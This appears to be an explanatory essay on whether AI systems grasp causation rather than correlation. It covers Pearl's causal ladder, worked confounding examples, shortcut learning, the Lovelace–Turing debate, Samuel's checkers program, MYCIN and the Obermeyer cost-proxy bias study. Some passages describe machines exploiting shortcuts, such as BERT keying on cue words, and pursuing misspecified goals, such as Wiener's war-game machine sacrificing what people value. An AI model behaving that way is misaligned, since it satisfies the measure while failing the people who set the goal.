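# Does AI Performance Reflect an Understanding of Cause and Effect?

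## What counts as understanding cause and effect

In artificial intelligence (AI) research, causal understanding means having learned what causes what, not just which things tend to occur together. An AI system can predict, advise and answer questions well without anyone being sure which of the two it has learned. The difference may never matter for a forecast, but it matters once somebody acts on the output, because a link that holds while people only observe can disappear when they intervene. Mitchell and Krakauer (2022), in *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models*, tie the question to how far people can trust machines to drive cars, diagnose diseases or care for the elderly. They also describe a divided research community, with 51% of 480 language-processing researchers in a 2022 survey agreeing that a model trained only on text could in principle understand language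 in some non-trivial sense, and 49% disagreeing.

That disagreement is partly about what the systems can do and partly about what "understand" means. Clarifying the meaning requires a few concepts from the study of causation, many of which the computer scientist Judea Pearl developed or made precise.

### Three kinds of question

*Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (Pearl, 2018) divides questions into those about association, intervention and counterfactuals. Writers on the subject usually picture these three types as the rungs of a ladder.

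An association is a statistical link between two things. If a shop's customers often buy toothpaste and floss together, the shop can expect the next customer who buys toothpaste to buy floss too, even without knowing why. The notation for an association is P(y | x), the probability of y given that one observes x.

An intervention sets a variable from outside. "What happens if we double the price?" is a question about an intervention, and Pearl points out that we cannot answer it from sales records alone. Past price rises had their own causes, and customers may react differently to a rise that the shop imposes. The probability of y given that somebody makes x happen is written P(y | do(x)).

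A falling barometer needle predicts a storm but doesn't cause it. Falling air pressure causes both, so pushing the needle down by hand does not affect the weather. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* expresses this difference in symbols, where observing the needle changes the probability of a storm but setting it does not. Air pressure here is a confounder, a common cause that makes two variables correlate even though neither affects the other.

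An intervention, in the strict sense, changes the supposed cause independently of everything else that affects the outcome, and affects the outcome only through that cause. Experimenters randomise to secure that independence. If an experimenter instead checks the air pressure and sets a barometer's needle to match, the needle's position will still predict storms. A drug study can fail the second condition if being given a pill makes patients feel better and the chemical in it does nothing.

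A counterfactual concerns a case that has already happened. Answering "Did the aspirin stop my headache?" requires knowing how I would have felt that same evening without the pill. Zhao, Yan and Hu (2026), in *Contextual Causality with Large Language Models*, contrast the general claim that smoking raises the risk of lung cancer with the question of whether smoking caused a specific patient's cancer. Courts regularly face questions like the second, since liability often depends on whether an injury would have occurred without the defendant's conduct.

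Answers to questions higher on the ladder determine the answers to those lower down, but not the reverse. Someone who knows what would have happened under every alternative also knows what an action will do and what to expect from observation alone.

### Causal models and causal graphs

A causal model describes which variables directly affect which others, and how. In its standard form, it has one equation per variable, which gives the variable's value from its direct causes and a term for whatever the model leaves out. A causal graph is a diagram of the same structure, with an arrow from each direct cause to its effect. The barometer's graph has an arrow from air pressure to the needle, another from air pressure to the storm, and none between the needle and the storm.

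To work out the result of an intervention, one replaces the equation for the variable being set with the chosen value and leaves the other equations unchanged. On the graph, this means erasing every arrow that points into that variable. Erasing the arrow from air pressure to the needle leaves no path between the needle and the storm.

Correlations do not fully determine cause and effect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives two small systems of equations that have the same solutions, and therefore the same correlations among the variables X, Y and Z. Y acts on Z in only one of them. Nobody could tell the systems apart by observation, but they imply different results for Z when somebody changes Y.

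### A worked example

A hypothetical hospital has records of 2,000 patients, half of whom received a treatment. Its doctors gave the treatment mainly to the severely ill.

| | Treated patients | Deaths among treated | Untreated patients | Deaths among untreated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 800 | 240 (30%) | 200 | 80 (40%) |
| Mild | 200 | 10 (5%) | 800 | 80 (10%) |
| All | 1,000 | 250 (25%) | 1,000 | 160 (16%) |

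Treated patients died more often than untreated patients (25% against 16%). A system trained on these records to predict death would learn that link, and if all we know about a patient is that she received the treatment, 25% is the right forecast. But withholding the treatment because of that link would be a serious mistake, since treated patients died less often among both the severely ill and the mildly ill. Severity is a confounder because it makes both treatment and death more likely.

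The causal graph has arrows from severity to treatment, from severity to death, and from treatment to death. Treating everyone means erasing the arrow from severity to treatment, because the doctors would no longer pick and choose. For a graph of this shape Pearl gives the adjustment formula

P(Y | do(X)) = Σ_z P(Y | X, Z = z) × P(Z = z)

where Y is death, X is treatment and Z is severity. In words: take the death rate within each severity group, then average the rates according to how common each group is among all patients. Half of the 2,000 patients are severe, so the weights are 0.5 and 0.5.

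Treat everyone: 0.30 × 0.5 + 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.175

Treat no one: 0.40 × 0.5 + 0.10 × 0.5 = 0.25

Treating everyone would lower the death rate to 17.5%, from the 25% expected if nobody were treated. The raw death rate among treated patients was also 25%, but that match is a coincidence. The raw rate weights the same two rates by the mix of patients the doctors happened to treat (0.30 × 0.8 + 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.25).

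The formula can be trusted only if the graph is correct. Suppose that doctors had assigned the treatment at random, that nurses recorded severity a week later, and that the treatment itself had made many patients severely ill. Severity would then be partly an effect of the treatment, so adjusting for it would be a mistake. The raw comparison would be correct, and the treatment would raise deaths from 16% to 25%. Yet every number in the table would stay the same. Pearl notes that when arrows connect all three variables, as they do here, the data can neither support nor refute the assumptions behind the graph. Choosing between the graphs requires knowing when the nurses recorded severity, or running an experiment.

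Even the right graph and the right formula are not enough to determine whether a severely ill patient who died after treatment would have lived without it. Suppose that of every 100 severe patients, 30 die with the treatment and 40 die without it. At least two explanations fit those figures. The treatment may save 10 patients and harm nobody, while 30 die either way and 60 live either way, so she would have died regardless. Or it may save 40, kill 30 who would otherwise have lived, and make no difference to the remaining 30, so the treatment killed her. A randomised trial of any size would find the same 30% and 40% death rates in both cases, because no trial can observe the same patient both with and without the treatment.

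The figures do give a range, but for this patient it runs from 0 to 100%, which is no help. For a severe patient who died untreated, the chance that the treatment would have saved them is between 25% and 100%, because it would have saved at least 10 of the 40 who die untreated. *Bounding Causal Effects and Counterfactuals* (2025) treats such ranges as what an analyst can still learn without a fully specified causal model, which would include the mechanism by which each patient responds.

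The philosopher Tim Maudlin has objected that an intervention already involves a counterfactual, which blurs the boundary between the ladder's upper two rungs. *Multiteam semantics for interventionist counterfactuals* (2023) recounts this objection and Pearl's reply that the rungs differ in a technical sense, and partly agrees with Maudlin about where the boundary should be. Some boundary is needed, because the two stories about the dead patient imply the same result for every trial but different answers about her. A theorem shows more generally that information on one rung almost never determines the answers on the rungs above, as the survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) summarizes it.

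### Where a system's connections come from

A hand-written program uses the connections that a programmer typed in. For example, a programmer might include the physical law that the distance an object falls is half the gravitational acceleration times the square of the time. The programmer may get the law wrong, but a reader can still see the connection in the code.

A trained predictor instead gets its connections through training. Its developers choose the data, the general form of the network and a measure of error. A training procedure then adjusts the network's numerical parameters until the error is small. Nobody specifies which features of the input the network should use, so it can use any pattern that reduces the error.

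Some of those patterns are shortcuts. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) define a shortcut as a decision rule that performs well on standard tests but fails when conditions change. They trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout. When position no longer predicted the shape, its accuracy fell to chance, because it had learned to use position and ignore shape.

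At least three rules would have sorted the original pictures: shape, position, and the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. Testing the network on more pictures with the same layout could not have revealed which rule it used. The same problem occurs with photographs, where networks that recognise cows on grass miss cows on a beach, and in medicine, where an X-ray model partly learned to recognise the hospital. Geirhos and colleagues report a similar laboratory anecdote about rats that seemed to distinguish subtly different colours on the walls of a maze, which was surprising given rats' eyesight. The rats were smelling the paint, and the ability disappeared once the experimenters controlled for odour.

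A shortcut is usually a real association, such as cows standing on grass or low barometer readings preceding storms. It becomes a problem when someone relies on it where whatever sustained it no longer operates. Which rule counts as intended also depends on what people want from the system, as Geirhos and colleagues concede.

A language model is a neural network trained to predict the next word, or fragment of a word, across a large body of text. Developers usually train it further to answer, reason and follow instructions. In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz (2025) reject the view that such a model does little more than tally which words follow which, for example that "dog" often follows "the best pet is a". They point to internal structures that nobody programmed and that emerge because they help with prediction. Language models do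 sometimes rely on shortcuts, however. An early one called BERT scored close to humans on a test of reasoning about arguments, but researchers found that words such as "not" gave away many of the answers. Mitchell and Krakauer report that when the researchers rewrote the items to remove this clue, BERT's score dropped to roughly chance.

Text also differs from hospital records in that it states what causes what and reports the results of experiments. A model that learns which words follow "aspirin relieves" has used associations between words to learn a statement about an intervention. Pearl wrote in 2018 that the learning machines of the day were confined almost entirely to association, and TechRadar's *Quote of the day by computer scientist Judea Pearl* says much the same about language models as recent as GPT-6 Astra. But this limit is less obvious than they suggest for a system whose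 training data are full of other people's causal conclusions.

### Causal knowledge and causal reasoning

Causal knowledge is knowing that a particular cause has a particular effect. Causal reasoning is working out a causal conclusion from given evidence. Causal knowledge is enough to answer "Does smoking cause lung cancer?" The hospital table requires reasoning because the drug is invented, so the 17.5% has to be worked out from the table and the statement of how the doctors chose their patients.

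Chi, Li and colleagues (2025) make much the same distinction for language models in *Unveiling Causal Reasoning in Large Language Models*. Level-1 causal reasoning quickly retrieves causal knowledge from the model's parameters or the text it is given. Level-2 reasoning slowly deduces causal conclusions, including new ones. Chi and colleagues concluded that language models managed only level-1 reasoning, but they tested models of the GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 generation, which newer ones have long since replaced, so this result is less durable than the distinction. They add that deduction is not always better, and that a good system would switch between the two, much as a doctor recalls the usual treatment for a common complaint and thinks harder about a strange one.

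In practice, recall and reasoning are hard to tell apart. If a model's training text contains a puzzle and its solution, a correct answer may be recall, even if a newcomer would need a lot of reasoning to solve the puzzle. Reasoning also depends on knowledge. A system that applies the adjustment formula to the wrong causal graph can do the arithmetic correctly and still give a confident wrong answer. Someone who saw only that answer could not tell whether the system lacked a fact or the ability to use it.

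### What "genuine understanding" could mean

People who say that a machine does or does not understand causes may mean different things by "understand." In Harvard Gazette's *Does AI understand?* (2025), the researcher Keyon Vafa says that the field has no consensus on the term. Four meanings come up often.

By the least demanding standard, a system understands a subject if it answers questions about it well enough. This standard is easy to test, but a system can easily meet it without knowing the subject. Zhao and colleagues warn that many tests of causal ability use multiple-choice questions, which a model may be able to answer from superficial cues.

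A stricter definition requires a system to keep answering correctly when conditions change. Car mechanics who understand engines can make sense of an engine they have never seen and say what will happen if one part changes. By this standard, the star-and-moon network fails as soon as the shapes move, and a system that recommends against the hospital's treatment fails as soon as anyone follows the recommendation. The standard can be more or less strict, because someone has to decide which changes a system should be expected to handle.

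Others judge understanding by whether a system has an internal causal model, rather than by its answers alone. Chen, Grimm and colleagues (2026), in *Machine understanding*, illustrate the difference with two imaginary systems that predict how far an object falls. One stores a table of past observations and scores 83% on a test. The other computes the distance from the law of gravity and scores 76%, because its formula ignores air resistance. Someone who equates understanding with performance will prefer the table, while someone who looks for an internal model will prefer the formula, which represents how distance depends on time. On the Moon, the formula would need one new number, while every entry in the table would be wrong. Chen and colleagues call these two views ability-based and model-based accounts, and *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) observes that the same machine can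 meet the first standard but not the second.

Researchers can also test for an internal model, though this is harder. Finding activity inside a network that matches some feature of the world shows only an association. Beckmann and Queloz also require the activity to play a causal role in what the network does. Researchers check this by intervening on the network itself, altering the activity and seeing whether the output changes.

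In the most demanding sense, understanding cause and effect means grasping why the cause produces the effect. A child who hears from a reliable adult that the Moon causes the tides knows the cause, but may have no idea how the Moon produces them. Strevens (2024) argues in *Grasp and Scientific Understanding* that having a correct explanation is not enough, because a person must also grasp it. Philosophers disagree about what grasping adds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) describes some who hold that it requires no abilities beyond those involved in ordinary knowledge. The feeling of understanding is a poor guide to whether someone understands. People often believe they know how a bicycle's pedals drive it forward, but turn out to be badly mistaken when they have to explain it.

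Interventionist accounts, such as the philosopher James Woodward's, explain grasping or "seeing" how things connect as the ability to answer questions about what would happen if things had been different. If Woodward is right, a machine that answers such questions correctly across a wide enough range has most of what it takes to understand cause and effect.

Sceptics of machine understanding think something would still be missing. John Searle imagined a person who writes fluent Chinese replies by following a rulebook, without understanding the language. The philosopher Cheryl Chen told the Harvard Gazette that genuine understanding requires being embedded in the world in a way that ChatGPT is not. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, go further and argue that words have literal meaning only with certain intentions behind them, which language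 models lack. None of these objections implies that a machine will get a particular question wrong, so test scores cannot refute them. Researchers can test whether a machine answers correctly, whether it still does so when conditions change and whether it has an internal causal model. Whether understanding cause and effect requires anything more is a philosophical dispute.

The evidence on AI systems divides along these lines. Mathematical results show what a system must have learned for its answers to stay correct when conditions change. Written tests check for correct answers, and the more careful ones alter the names, wording or facts to see whether the system still answers correctly. In other tests the system runs its own experiments, so it must change the conditions itself and learn from the results. Studies of trained networks look for the internal causal model. Moving a medical prediction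 model to a new hospital changes the conditions without anyone having to design a test. Trials of people who use AI assistance measure whether a person and a system decide better together than the person would alone. These trials study what Chen and colleagues call a distributed system, and any understanding it has need not be in the machine.

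## Does a machine know only what its programmers understood?

A common objection is that a computer follows instructions, so a programmer must already have known anything it knows about causes. If that were true, nobody would need to test AI systems for causal knowledge, because their builders could write down what the systems knew. The objection is older than the electronic computer, and people have meant different things by it, some of which are true.

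### Lovelace's objection and Turing's reply

In 1843 Ada Lovelace published an English translation of an article about the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never built. In Note G, the last of seven notes she added, she warned readers against exaggerated ideas of the machine's powers. She wrote that it "can do whatever we know how to order it to perform", but that it cannot originate anything or anticipate any truth. She saw its job as helping people use what they already know.

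Lovelace thought the engine could produce results that nobody had already worked out. In an earlier note, she wrote that it could solve a formula nobody had solved before, as long as somebody knew which operations to perform. Her example was the Moon's orbit, for which astronomers had published conflicting figures. She expected the engine to eliminate their errors of calculation.

A hand-written program may differ from what its author understood, because even a known method can be written down incorrectly. Note G includes a table of operations for computing the Bernoulli numbers, a sequence used in many branches of mathematics, and one division in the table has its two numbers swapped. The engine would have carried out the division as printed.

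Some writers still agree with Lovelace. *No Ghost in the Machine*, Mark Halpern's essay in The American Scholar, treats her comment as the last word on what computers are and can be. He takes it to mean that a computer can do everything we know how to instruct it to do, and nothing else. He therefore credits computers' impressive feats to people getting better at devising algorithms. Julie May makes a shorter version of the argument in a letter to the Los Angeles Times, *There is no rogue AI, only rogue program directors*. She applies the watchword of a 1950s computing office, "garbage in, garbage out", to AI and concludes that technology executives are responsible for what their systems produce. They may well be, but a company can be responsible for a system's output without knowing which connections produced it.

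The best-known reply to Lovelace comes from the mathematician Alan Turing (1950). He considered a variant of her claim, that a machine can never surprise us, and answered that machines frequently surprised him. He admitted that this was largely because he predicted their behaviour with hurried, careless calculations. Halpern objects that surprise is an unreliable basis for an argument, and he has a point, since a surprise may mean only that the observer predicted badly.

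Turing traced the mistake to the false assumption that as soon as a mind has a fact, it also has all the consequences of that fact. He thought philosophers and mathematicians were especially prone to this assumption, which leads them to see no value in merely working consequences out. Anyone who knows the rules of chess has, in a sense, all the information needed to play perfectly, but nobody does.

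In his second reply, Turing suggested writing a simple program that imitates a child's mind and then teaching it, instead of writing one that imitates an adult's. The machine's teacher would often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside". Turing argued that a computer can learn while obeying fixed rules, because those rules determine how other, more temporary rules change. He compared the fixed rules to the Constitution of the United States, which stays in force while legislators pass and repeal laws under it.

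Halpern accuses Turing of a shabby move for pointing out that Lovelace never wrote that the engine could do *only* what we know how to order. Halpern is probably right that she meant "only", since in her next sentence she denies that the engine can anticipate truths. But the argument from learning doesn't depend on that word, because people do know how to order a machine to adjust itself until its errors are small, and they can give that order without knowing what the machine will contain afterwards.

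In his account of machine learning, Halpern describes a program that learns to recognise cats from thousands of pictures, and concedes that we don't know what it looks for. It might be checking a single pixel in the upper right corner. He adds that investigators will eventually work out what such programs do, and that the programs will then look like ordinary software. That may be a good argument against calling the program a thinker, but it doesn't defend the idea that a machine knows only what its programmers understood, because the investigators would be finding out something the programmers had not known.

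### A program that beat its author

The argument soon had a real machine to refer to. In 1959 Arthur Samuel, a researcher at IBM, described a computer program that learned to play checkers (draughts) better than he could, after eight to ten hours of machine play. It looked a few moves ahead, gave each resulting position a score, and worked backwards on the assumption that each side would choose its best move. The score was a weighted sum:

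score = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + w₃f₃ + …

Each f is a measurable feature of the board, such as one side's lead in pieces, and each w sets how much that feature counts.

Samuel gave the program the rules of the game, a sense of direction and a list of features that he thought might matter. He described the list as redundant and incomplete. He didn't know how much weight each feature should have, or even whether it was good or bad, so he left both unspecified. He also chose not to improve the program's play by giving it standard openings. The program could play both sides of a game, which worked especially well early in its training.

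A simpler version learned by storing positions it had met, along with the scores it had computed by looking ahead, say, three moves. When one of those positions later turned up at the end of another three-move search, its stored score took account of three further moves, so the program was in effect looking six moves ahead. It could then store the improved score and look even further ahead the next time. Samuel wrote the procedure, but the program built up its record of good and bad positions by playing.

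He nevertheless contributed a great deal to the program. He tried several ways of scoring positions without the usual checkers concepts, and none worked. He also knew of the idea of training a randomly connected network by reward and punishment, but he thought practical devices of that kind were a long way off. Today's neural networks are much closer to that approach, and their makers usually supply far fewer of the concepts.

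In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, the mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960) used checkers programs as evidence against the popular belief that a machine can produce only what someone put into it. By his account, the programs could beat the person who programmed them after 10 to 20 hours. He thought they showed originality in their unforeseen tactics, and even in how they weighted different parts of their strategy, although they could consider only a fixed list of factors. They were clumsy at finishing off a beaten opponent because most of them used the same strategy throughout the game.

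Wiener worried more about control than about originality. He wrote that automatic programming deprives designers of an effective understanding of many of the steps by which a machine reaches its conclusions. People might eventually work out those steps, but a machine acts quickly and could do damage before they did.

Samuel disagreed four months later in the same journal, *Science*. He says that a machine is not a genie and that, apart from rare malfunctions, "nothing comes out which has not been put in", in a passage reproduced in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*. He argues that any intentions the machine seems to have are the programmer's own or are derived from them by rules the programmer specified.

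Samuel's position is odd for someone who wrote that program, but he and Wiener were largely talking about different things. Samuel was writing about intentions, and his program's goal was certainly his own. Wiener was writing about whether designers understand how a machine pursues its goal, and Samuel's own paper supports him on this, because it reports that nobody had specified the weights. Samuel could be said to have put the weights in indirectly, by writing the procedure that found them. But if "put in" covers everything that follows from a procedure, however long it takes to work out, then the claim is true of every program and doesn't show what programmers understand. Inferring that they understood everything they "put in" is the mistake Turing had described ten years earlier.

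Samuel (1981) had not changed his mind about the dangers, even though computers had improved. In comments on an older paper by Wiener, he called Wiener's later preoccupation with automation almost paranoid and accused Wiener's followers of blaming the computer for human failings.

### Rule-based medicine, where the claim is nearly true

The claim best fits expert systems, programs that researchers built by interviewing specialists and writing down what they said as rules. MYCIN, which a Stanford team developed in the 1970s, advised doctors on bacterial infections. One of its rules, paraphrased, is that if the patient has a primary blood infection, the laboratory grew the organism from a normally sterile part of the body, and the organism probably entered through the gut, there is suggestive evidence, with a strength of 0.7, that the organism is *Bacteroides*.

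People supplied every part of that rule. *Bacteroides* lives in the gut, and a doctor who knows this can see why an infection that began there suggests this organism. Doctors also chose the 0.7 to express how strongly they thought the evidence supports the conclusion. To identify an organism, the program searched for rules whose conclusions named one, checked their conditions, and prompted the user for any missing facts. If the user asked why a fact was needed, the program displayed the rule it was working on. Anyone could trace a recommendation back through the rules to statements that a specialist had made.

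MYCIN still performed well. In a trial that Victor Yu and colleagues published in 1979, eight specialists assessed treatment recommendations for ten patients with meningitis without knowing which came from the program. They rated 65% of MYCIN's recommendations acceptable, compared with 42.5% to 62.5% for five members of the Stanford faculty. A program that has only the connections people gave it can therefore outperform people by applying all of them every time.

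In one respect MYCIN contained less than its programmers understood, because a rule could state a conclusion without the causal reasoning behind it. William Clancey's *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System* (1983) discusses a rule against giving the antibiotic tetracycline to children under eight. The drug binds to growing bones and teeth and can stain the teeth permanently. The doctors knew that, but the rule mentioned only the child's age. If a chemist had invented a form of tetracycline that did not bind to teeth, a doctor who knew the reason for the rule could have dropped the restriction, but MYCIN would have kept applying it.

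### Connections that nobody supplied

A clear case of a system learning something its makers did not know requires a connection that no expert had written down. Poplin and colleagues (2018), in *Prediction of Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Photographs via Deep Learning*, found one in photographs of the back of the eye. They trained neural networks on images from 284,335 patients, along with details from their records such as age, sex, blood pressure and smoking. They then tested the networks on two other groups of 12,026 and 999 patients.

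The network could tell a man's retina from a woman's in such a photograph, which eye doctors could not do. Its AUC (area under the curve) was 0.97, meaning that for a man and a woman picked at random, it gives the man's photograph the higher "male" score 97% of the time. Guessing would give 50%. The networks also estimated a patient's age with an average error of 3.26 years.

People took the photographs, recorded each patient's sex, and told the network to predict sex from the photographs. They didn't tell it how the two were connected, because they didn't know, and they couldn't work it out from the network's predictions afterwards. Poplin and colleagues produced maps of the parts of each image that most influenced the prediction, and for sex these highlighted the optic disc, the blood vessels and the macula, the area responsible for sharp central vision. The maps showed where the differences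 between the sexes lay, but not what they were.

The result refutes the claim about programmers, but it provides little evidence about causal understanding. A person's sex presumably affects the eye through development and hormones, while altering the eye would not change anyone's sex. The network needed only the association between the two, which it could have learned equally well if the causation had run the other way, so it could have succeeded without a causal model.

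Mathematics offers more dramatic examples. On 2 December 2026 Anthropic posted a five-page paper, signed by its model Claude, that settled the invariant subspace problem. The problem concerns linear operators, which are rules that transform the points of a space while preserving sums and multiples. In an ordinary space of two or more dimensions with complex coordinates, every such operator maps at least one line through the origin into itself. Mathematicians had wondered for decades whether every bounded operator on an infinite-dimensional Hilbert space similarly maps some closed subspace, other than the zero point and the whole space, into itself. The paper constructs an operator that does not. According to *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (Matemáticas y sus fronteras, December 2026), an internal Anthropic model found the argument, the company's researchers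 confirmed it, and a formal version passed computer proof checkers.

In other cases, the people involved have said how little they contributed. In November 2026, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted a method for finding the links with the lowest total weight that connect every point in a network. It runs in time proportional to the network's size and doesn't use randomness. Finding such a method had also been an open problem for decades. Scott Aaronson (November 2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, quotes their statement that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI". Their role was to verify, simplify and explain those ideas.

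These results were already implicit in axioms and methods that people had written down, and the models had learned from human mathematics, as a follower of Lovelace might object. But the same is true of human mathematicians, who learn from textbooks and prove things that follow from axioms. People can also understand the premises of a result without understanding the result itself, as did the mathematicians who tried and failed to settle the invariant subspace problem.

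However, mathematical discovery is not evidence that a system knows what causes what in the physical world. A proof follows from definitions and axioms, so a computer can check it without observing anything. But as in the hospital example, deduction from a table of deaths alone cannot settle whether a treatment helps or harms.

### What people still choose

Programmers need not understand the connections that a learned system uses, but somebody decides what it learns from and what counts as success. Samuel, for example, had to tell his checkers program that having more pieces than the opponent is good. He noted that if he had told it the opposite, the program would have played "give-away" checkers, in which the aim is to lose one's pieces, and would have become better at that game as it learned.

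Wiener saw the same danger on a larger scale. A machine trained on war games might win on points while sacrificing everything the country cared about, including its survival, if the rules for victory did not match what people wanted. He also gave the example of a bottle factory programmed for maximum output, which could bankrupt its owner by making bottles that no one would buy. In such cases, the person who sets the goal knows exactly what the goal is, but may not know what will happen when the machine pursues it.

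Something like this happened in American health care. Hospitals and insurers used commercial algorithms to choose patients with complex needs for programmes offering extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. *Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm Used to Manage the Health of Populations* (Obermeyer et al., 2019) examined one widely used algorithm's scores for primary care patients at a large academic hospital, 6,079 of whom identified as Black and 43,539 as White. Patients who scored above the 97th percentile qualified automatically for the extra help. The researchers compared the scores with the patients' health, using diagnoses, laboratory results and other records.

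At the same score, Black patients were sicker than White patients. Around the 97th percentile, they had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients. Obermeyer and colleagues simulated a fairer selection by replacing healthier White patients above the threshold for automatic qualification with sicker Black patients below it until the gap in health closed. This raised the Black share of those who qualified automatically from 17.7% to 46.5%.

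The algorithm predicted how much each patient's care would cost in the coming year, without using race as an input. Its developers treated cost as a stand-in for how much care the patient needed. It predicted cost well, and Black and White patients with the same score went on to have about the same costs. But cost also depends on whether a patient reaches a doctor and whether the doctor orders tests and treatment. Black patients cost an average of $1,801 a year less than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions, largely because they received less care. Black patients therefore had to be sicker than White patients to get the same score.

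In a causal graph, cost has one arrow coming from need and another from access to care. Using cost in place of need works if access is the same for everyone. Where it isn't, an accurate forecast of cost systematically underestimates the needs of people who struggle to get treated. This error comes from the choice of what to predict, and it would occur even if the billing records were perfectly accurate.

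People had chosen the algorithm's target, so they could change it. Obermeyer and colleagues worked with the manufacturer on a version that predicted a combination of cost and health. At the same score, Black patients had been sicker than white patients, and the new version reduced that gap by 84%.

The case supports Samuel's view that the goal comes from people, but it does not show that people understand what they have asked for. The developers knew they were predicting cost but apparently did not know that the algorithm would give a sicker Black patient the same score as a healthier White one, and its accuracy at predicting cost gave them no reason to suspect this.

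A learned system can therefore contain useful connections that its makers have never noticed, like the one between sex and the retina, and harmful ones that they would have removed had they known. Training can keep both kinds because both reduce the measured error. Medical prediction models, for example, have learned dangerous connections that their designers missed. Asking the programmers is not enough to find out what a network has learned, but researchers now have methods for looking inside it.

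## What mathematical results say about learning causes

Some conclusions about what a system has learned follow from its training data or from what it can do, without looking inside it. One group of theorems shows that observation, in any amount, does not in general determine what causes what. Another shows that a system that keeps succeeding when its surroundings change in enough ways must have learned the causes. These results are compatible, and together they imply that observation alone cannot guarantee that a system will cope with change, so a system that does cope with a wide range of changes must have got causal information from another source.

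### What observation leaves open

Suppose a factory machine vibrates half the time. It runs hot 80% of the time when it is vibrating and 20% of the time when it is still. With X = 1 for "vibrating" and Y = 1 for "hot", that is

P(X = 1) = 0.5, P(Y = 1 | X = 1) = 0.8, P(Y = 1 | X = 0) = 0.2

These figures determine how often each combination occurs:

| | Hot | Not hot |
|---|---|---|
| Vibrating | 40% | 10% |
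| Still | 10% | 40% |

Vibration might cause heat through friction, or heat might cause vibration by warping a part. The table is symmetrical, so it fits both explanations equally well. A million more readings would make the four percentages more precise but wouldn't show which explanation is right.

The two stories give different probabilities that the machine will be hot when an engineer shakes it. If vibration causes heat, P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)) is 0.8. If heat causes vibration, it is 0.5, because shaking the machine does not warm it and it is hot half the time anyway. Fitting a damper to stop the vibration would cut the time the machine runs hot from 50% to 20% in the first story, but would not change it in the second.

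A worn bearing could also cause both vibration and heat. Once we allow for confounders like this, we can conclude from the table only that P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)) is between 0.4 and 0.9. The machine is vibrating and hot 40% of the time, and vibrating but not hot 10% of the time. The other 50% of the time it isn't vibrating, and nobody has seen what shaking it would do. Shaking it then might always make it hot, or never.

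The causal hierarchy theorem, which Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues proved in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (2022), shows that this problem is typical. Part of the theorem, as restated in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024), is that being able to answer every question about associations is almost always insufficient for answering every question about interventions. "Almost always" means that if we picked the numbers in a causal model at random, the probability of getting a model where it is sufficient would be zero.

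The theorem applies to data with no added causal assumptions. In the hospital example, we could calculate the effect of treating everyone because we knew how the doctors chose which patients to treat. Assumptions about the form of a relationship can also help show which variable is the cause. For example, if Y is a curved function of X plus noise that is unrelated to X, the same kind of description usually won't fit the data with X and Y swapped.

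Pearl used limits like these to argue that machine learning, as practised in 2018, could not lead to human-level intelligence without a model of reality to guide it. He has also described deep learning's achievements as curve fitting, which means finding a function that passes close to the data. In the factory example, a perfectly fitted curve would forecast heat from vibration as accurately as possible, but the engineer would still not know whether to buy the damper.

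### Where else causal information can come from

Pearl's argument holds for a system that receives only observations of the variables in question. Language models receive more than that, as do systems that can act.

A maintenance report might describe how engineers damped a machine's vibration and the machine kept overheating. A language model can learn from that, as it can from text about aspirin. This doesn't contradict the causal hierarchy theorem, because the theorem is about what can be learned from readings of vibration and heat alone, which are not enough to determine whether one causes the other. The report also describes an intervention and its result.

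*Causal Parrots* (Zečević, Willig and colleagues, 2023) conjectures that when language models succeed at causal inference, they are reciting causal facts from their training text, like parrots. Readings from weather stations, for example, show that higher places are colder but not which variable affects the other, whereas an encyclopedia states that temperature depends on altitude. A language model trained on the encyclopedia can give the right answer, but it may do so only because the question and the answer often appear together in text. The paper calls this a correlation between causal facts. From their experiments, Zečević and colleagues concluded that the models of the time were poor even at reciting such facts.

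The argument shows that a correct answer to a familiar causal question is poor evidence of causal reasoning. To test whether a model can reason, researchers have to ask questions whose answers nobody has written down. Recited facts may still be useful causal knowledge. Most people know that smoking causes lung cancer because somebody told them, and they can use that fact to decide whether to smoke. The claim that language models can only recite is a conjecture about how they succeed. It would be false if a model worked out the effect of an intervention in an invented system from a description it had not been trained on.

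Acting is the other way to get causal information. An engineer can settle the factory question by shaking the machine a few times. *Passive Learning of Active Causal Strategies in Agents and Language Models* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2023) shows that a system can learn how to experiment even if it is trained only on records of what others did. Suppose the records show an expert who, in each new situation, first changes some variables to see what they affect and then uses the results to reach a goal. By imitating the expert, the system can learn to do the same. If it can act after training, it can then discover causal links that were never in its training data.

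Lampinen and colleagues trained agents to imitate an expert in small simulated causal systems. The agents then found and used causal links that had been left out of the training data. Language models could also extend an experimentation strategy to new cases after seeing a few examples with explanations in their prompt.

"Passive" here means that the learner did not choose the actions in the records. Somebody else did, so the records show the results of interventions and are not merely observational. The system also has to be able to intervene when people use it. A model that has learned how to experiment but can only answer questions about the table above can't tell any better than anyone else whether the damper will work.

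### Why success under change requires causal structure

Richens and Everitt, who work at Google DeepMind, asked whether an agent must learn a causal model to cope with change. They concluded that any agent that copes with enough kinds of change must have learned one, regardless of its design or training.

In the decision task, the agent observes some or none of the variables in its environment and makes one decision. Its payoff depends on that decision and on the environment. The agent's regret is how far its average payoff falls short of the best achievable. The theorem assumes a regret bound, meaning that the agent's regret stays below some figure δ after each of a large set of changes to the environment, without retraining.

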